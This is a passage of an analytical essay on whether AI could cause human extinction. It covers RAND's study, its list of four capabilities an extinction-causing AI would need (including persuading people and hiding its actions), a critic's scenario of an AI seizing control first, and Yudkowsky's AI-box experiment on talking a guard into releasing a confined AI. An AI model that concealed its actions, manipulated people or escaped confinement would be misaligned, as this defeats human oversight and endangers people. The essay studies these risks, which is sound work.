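Alvin Moon, who worked on those indicators, had also taken part in a more direct study at RAND, best known for its cold-war work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only complete extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would not count, because it would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

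The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They thought that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world. They could not decide whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle was that the AI system would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause extinction, but mass production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's description of this as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it was unclear to the team how AI would help to bring it about.

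The conclusion about nuclear weapons combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The first is that today's safeguards prevent AI from causing the weapons to be used. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the RAND report limited this claim to the situation "at present" and warned that it could change if governments gave AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. The second is that a nuclear war would leave survivors, which other experts dispute. *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams) reports that a commission of *The Lancet* named nuclear war and the misuse of AI as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century, though it considered both unlikely.

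A single scenario would be enough to refute the RAND hypothesis, but whether any scenario qualifies depends on what "conclusively" means. If a scenario only has to be physically possible, the greenhouse gas scenario comes close to refuting it, and the remaining question is whether AI has to play an essential part. If someone has to prove that an AI system would succeed at every step, no scenario involving an unbuilt system could qualify, so nothing could refute the hypothesis. The test would have been better if Vermeer and his colleagues had said beforehand which meaning they intended.

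It is tempting to treat an unsuccessful search by experts as support for the hypothesis. How much support it gives depends on how likely they were to find a scenario if one existed. Let H be the hypothesis that there is none, and m the chance that a search misses one that does exist. If the search finds nothing, then

P(H | nothing found) = P(H) / (P(H) + m × P(not H))

Suppose someone initially gives H a probability of 50 per cent. If the search had a 10 per cent chance of missing an existing scenario, finding nothing would raise the probability of H to 91 per cent. If the chance of missing it were 80 per cent, the probability of H would rise only to 56 per cent. A search by people in 1900 for ways humanity might destroy itself would have missed nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered fission. A superintelligence might similarly use discoveries no one has made yet, so m, the probability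 of missing a scenario, seems likely to be high. In any case, RAND's search did find something, since the team could not rule out disease and thought that greenhouse gases might refute their hypothesis.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to these three methods, and that people can't predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. A reader replied that a hostile AI system would still have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should offer their own scenario. The request is reasonable, but failing to meet it is only weak evidence against the critics. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, has admitted that specific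 scenarios are "very difficult to convey".

The Observatory's stronger point is that an AI system could take control first and kill people later. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01 per cent. An AI system that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extinction, but the Dutch surrendered to a country with an army and an air force. The critics still have to explain how an AI system would acquire comparable power. They accept that calculations could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario, and call this "an inherently frustrating property" of the risk.

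The most useful result for further research may be RAND's list of four things an AI system would need to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the necessary physical systems
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human maintenance

The team concluded that a system lacking any one of these would fail. Researchers can already measure how persuasive AI systems are and how well they conceal their actions, and can track how much physical machinery people connect to them. A power station or chip factory that ran for years without human workers would be a clear warning sign about the last item.

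But the first item conflicts with Kovarik and his co-authors' argument, in which an AI system destroys people while pursuing something else, without needing to want anyone dead. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, finds extinction implausible in its three scenarios unless someone intends it. Both can be right, because nobody would make greenhouse gases on that scale by accident with present-day industry, but a system powerful enough to rebuild the Earth's surface might not need the intention. Anyone who uses the RAND list to judge a superintelligence therefore assumes that the most dangerous systems will use the methods RAND studied.

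Vermeer rejects stopping AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits. In Scientific American, he instead recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers, so the case for them doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous AI is.

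### People in a simulated future

Two items on RAND's list depend on how people would respond to an AI system, and researchers can study people now. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose controlled experiments in which researchers place participants in a simulation of a technology that doesn't exist yet, change one feature at a time, and measure what people think and do. They published the proposal in *Nature* to encourage other behavioural scientists to run such experiments and share their methods.

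Their reason is a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer while it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects. By the time its effects are clear, habits and institutions have formed around it and are hard to change. Rahwan and his co-authors think that experiments done before social media arrived might have revealed its tendency to reward outrage early enough to do something about it.

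A 2013 study at the University of Manitoba shows how the method can work. Derek Cormier and colleagues asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand, a very dull task, and told them they could stop whenever they liked. When a volunteer tried to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue. Some volunteers had a human experimenter, and others had a small robot that a hidden researcher controlled. With the human, 86 per cent of volunteers kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. Only 27 people took part, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that a machine may not need force or clever argument to get some people to do what it tells them.

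External validity is the main difficulty, and it takes an unusual form. A normal experiment tends to become less relevant as the world changes, whereas Rahwan and colleagues hope that theirs will become more relevant as the technology arrives. They identify three ways this can fail:

- **People may not behave as they would in the real future.** They often predict their own feelings badly even in familiar situations.
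- **The technology may turn out differently.** About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction.
- **Society may change.** The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

More realistic simulations help mainly with the first problem. Researchers studying self-driving cars began with written descriptions of unavoidable accidents, moved on to interactive pictures and now use virtual reality. In an early survey by the three researchers who wrote the *Nature* article, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but participants preferred to buy a car that would protect its passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million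 decisions about such accidents from people around the world.

Rahwan and his co-authors credit this work with informing policy and legislation, though they are judging their own research. It is too early to know whether the work predicted what people will do. Driverless taxis now operate in some cities, but their passengers don't choose how the car would behave in a crash, and nobody can yet buy a fully autonomous car.

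Researchers can better check another group of studies, from about ten years ago, which found that people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, partly because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Many people now deal with AI agents at work or as customers, so researchers could repeat the experiments with real agents and see how many of the results hold. If most did, we would have more reason to trust similar studies of systems that don't exist yet.

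Even so, Rahwan and his co-authors advise against applying the method to the most ambitious AI scenarios. They recommend studying technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, effects that appear within the length of an experiment, and changes moderate enough that participants can still imagine the rest of their lives. Superintelligence meets none of these conditions. They suggest studying narrower uses of AI instead, such as self-driving cars or systems that decide which patients to treat first.

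Another problem with simulating a superintelligence is that a person has to play it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried an informal version, now known as the AI-box experiment. He played an AI locked inside a computer and tried to persuade another person, who played its guard, to let it out, using only text chat. The guards were sure beforehand that they would refuse. He reported that he won the first two games and one of three later games for larger stakes. He has never published the transcripts, so nobody can check how he did it or whether other people would have given in.

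Such an experiment could still give the kind of lower bound Drexler was looking for. If a person can talk a determined guard into opening the box, a superintelligence presumably could too, but if the person fails, a superintelligence might still succeed. The bound also depends on the auxiliary assumption that players resist as hard as real guards would. Someone playing a game has little to lose by giving in, and a real guard who believed that everyone's lives were at stake might be much harder to persuade.
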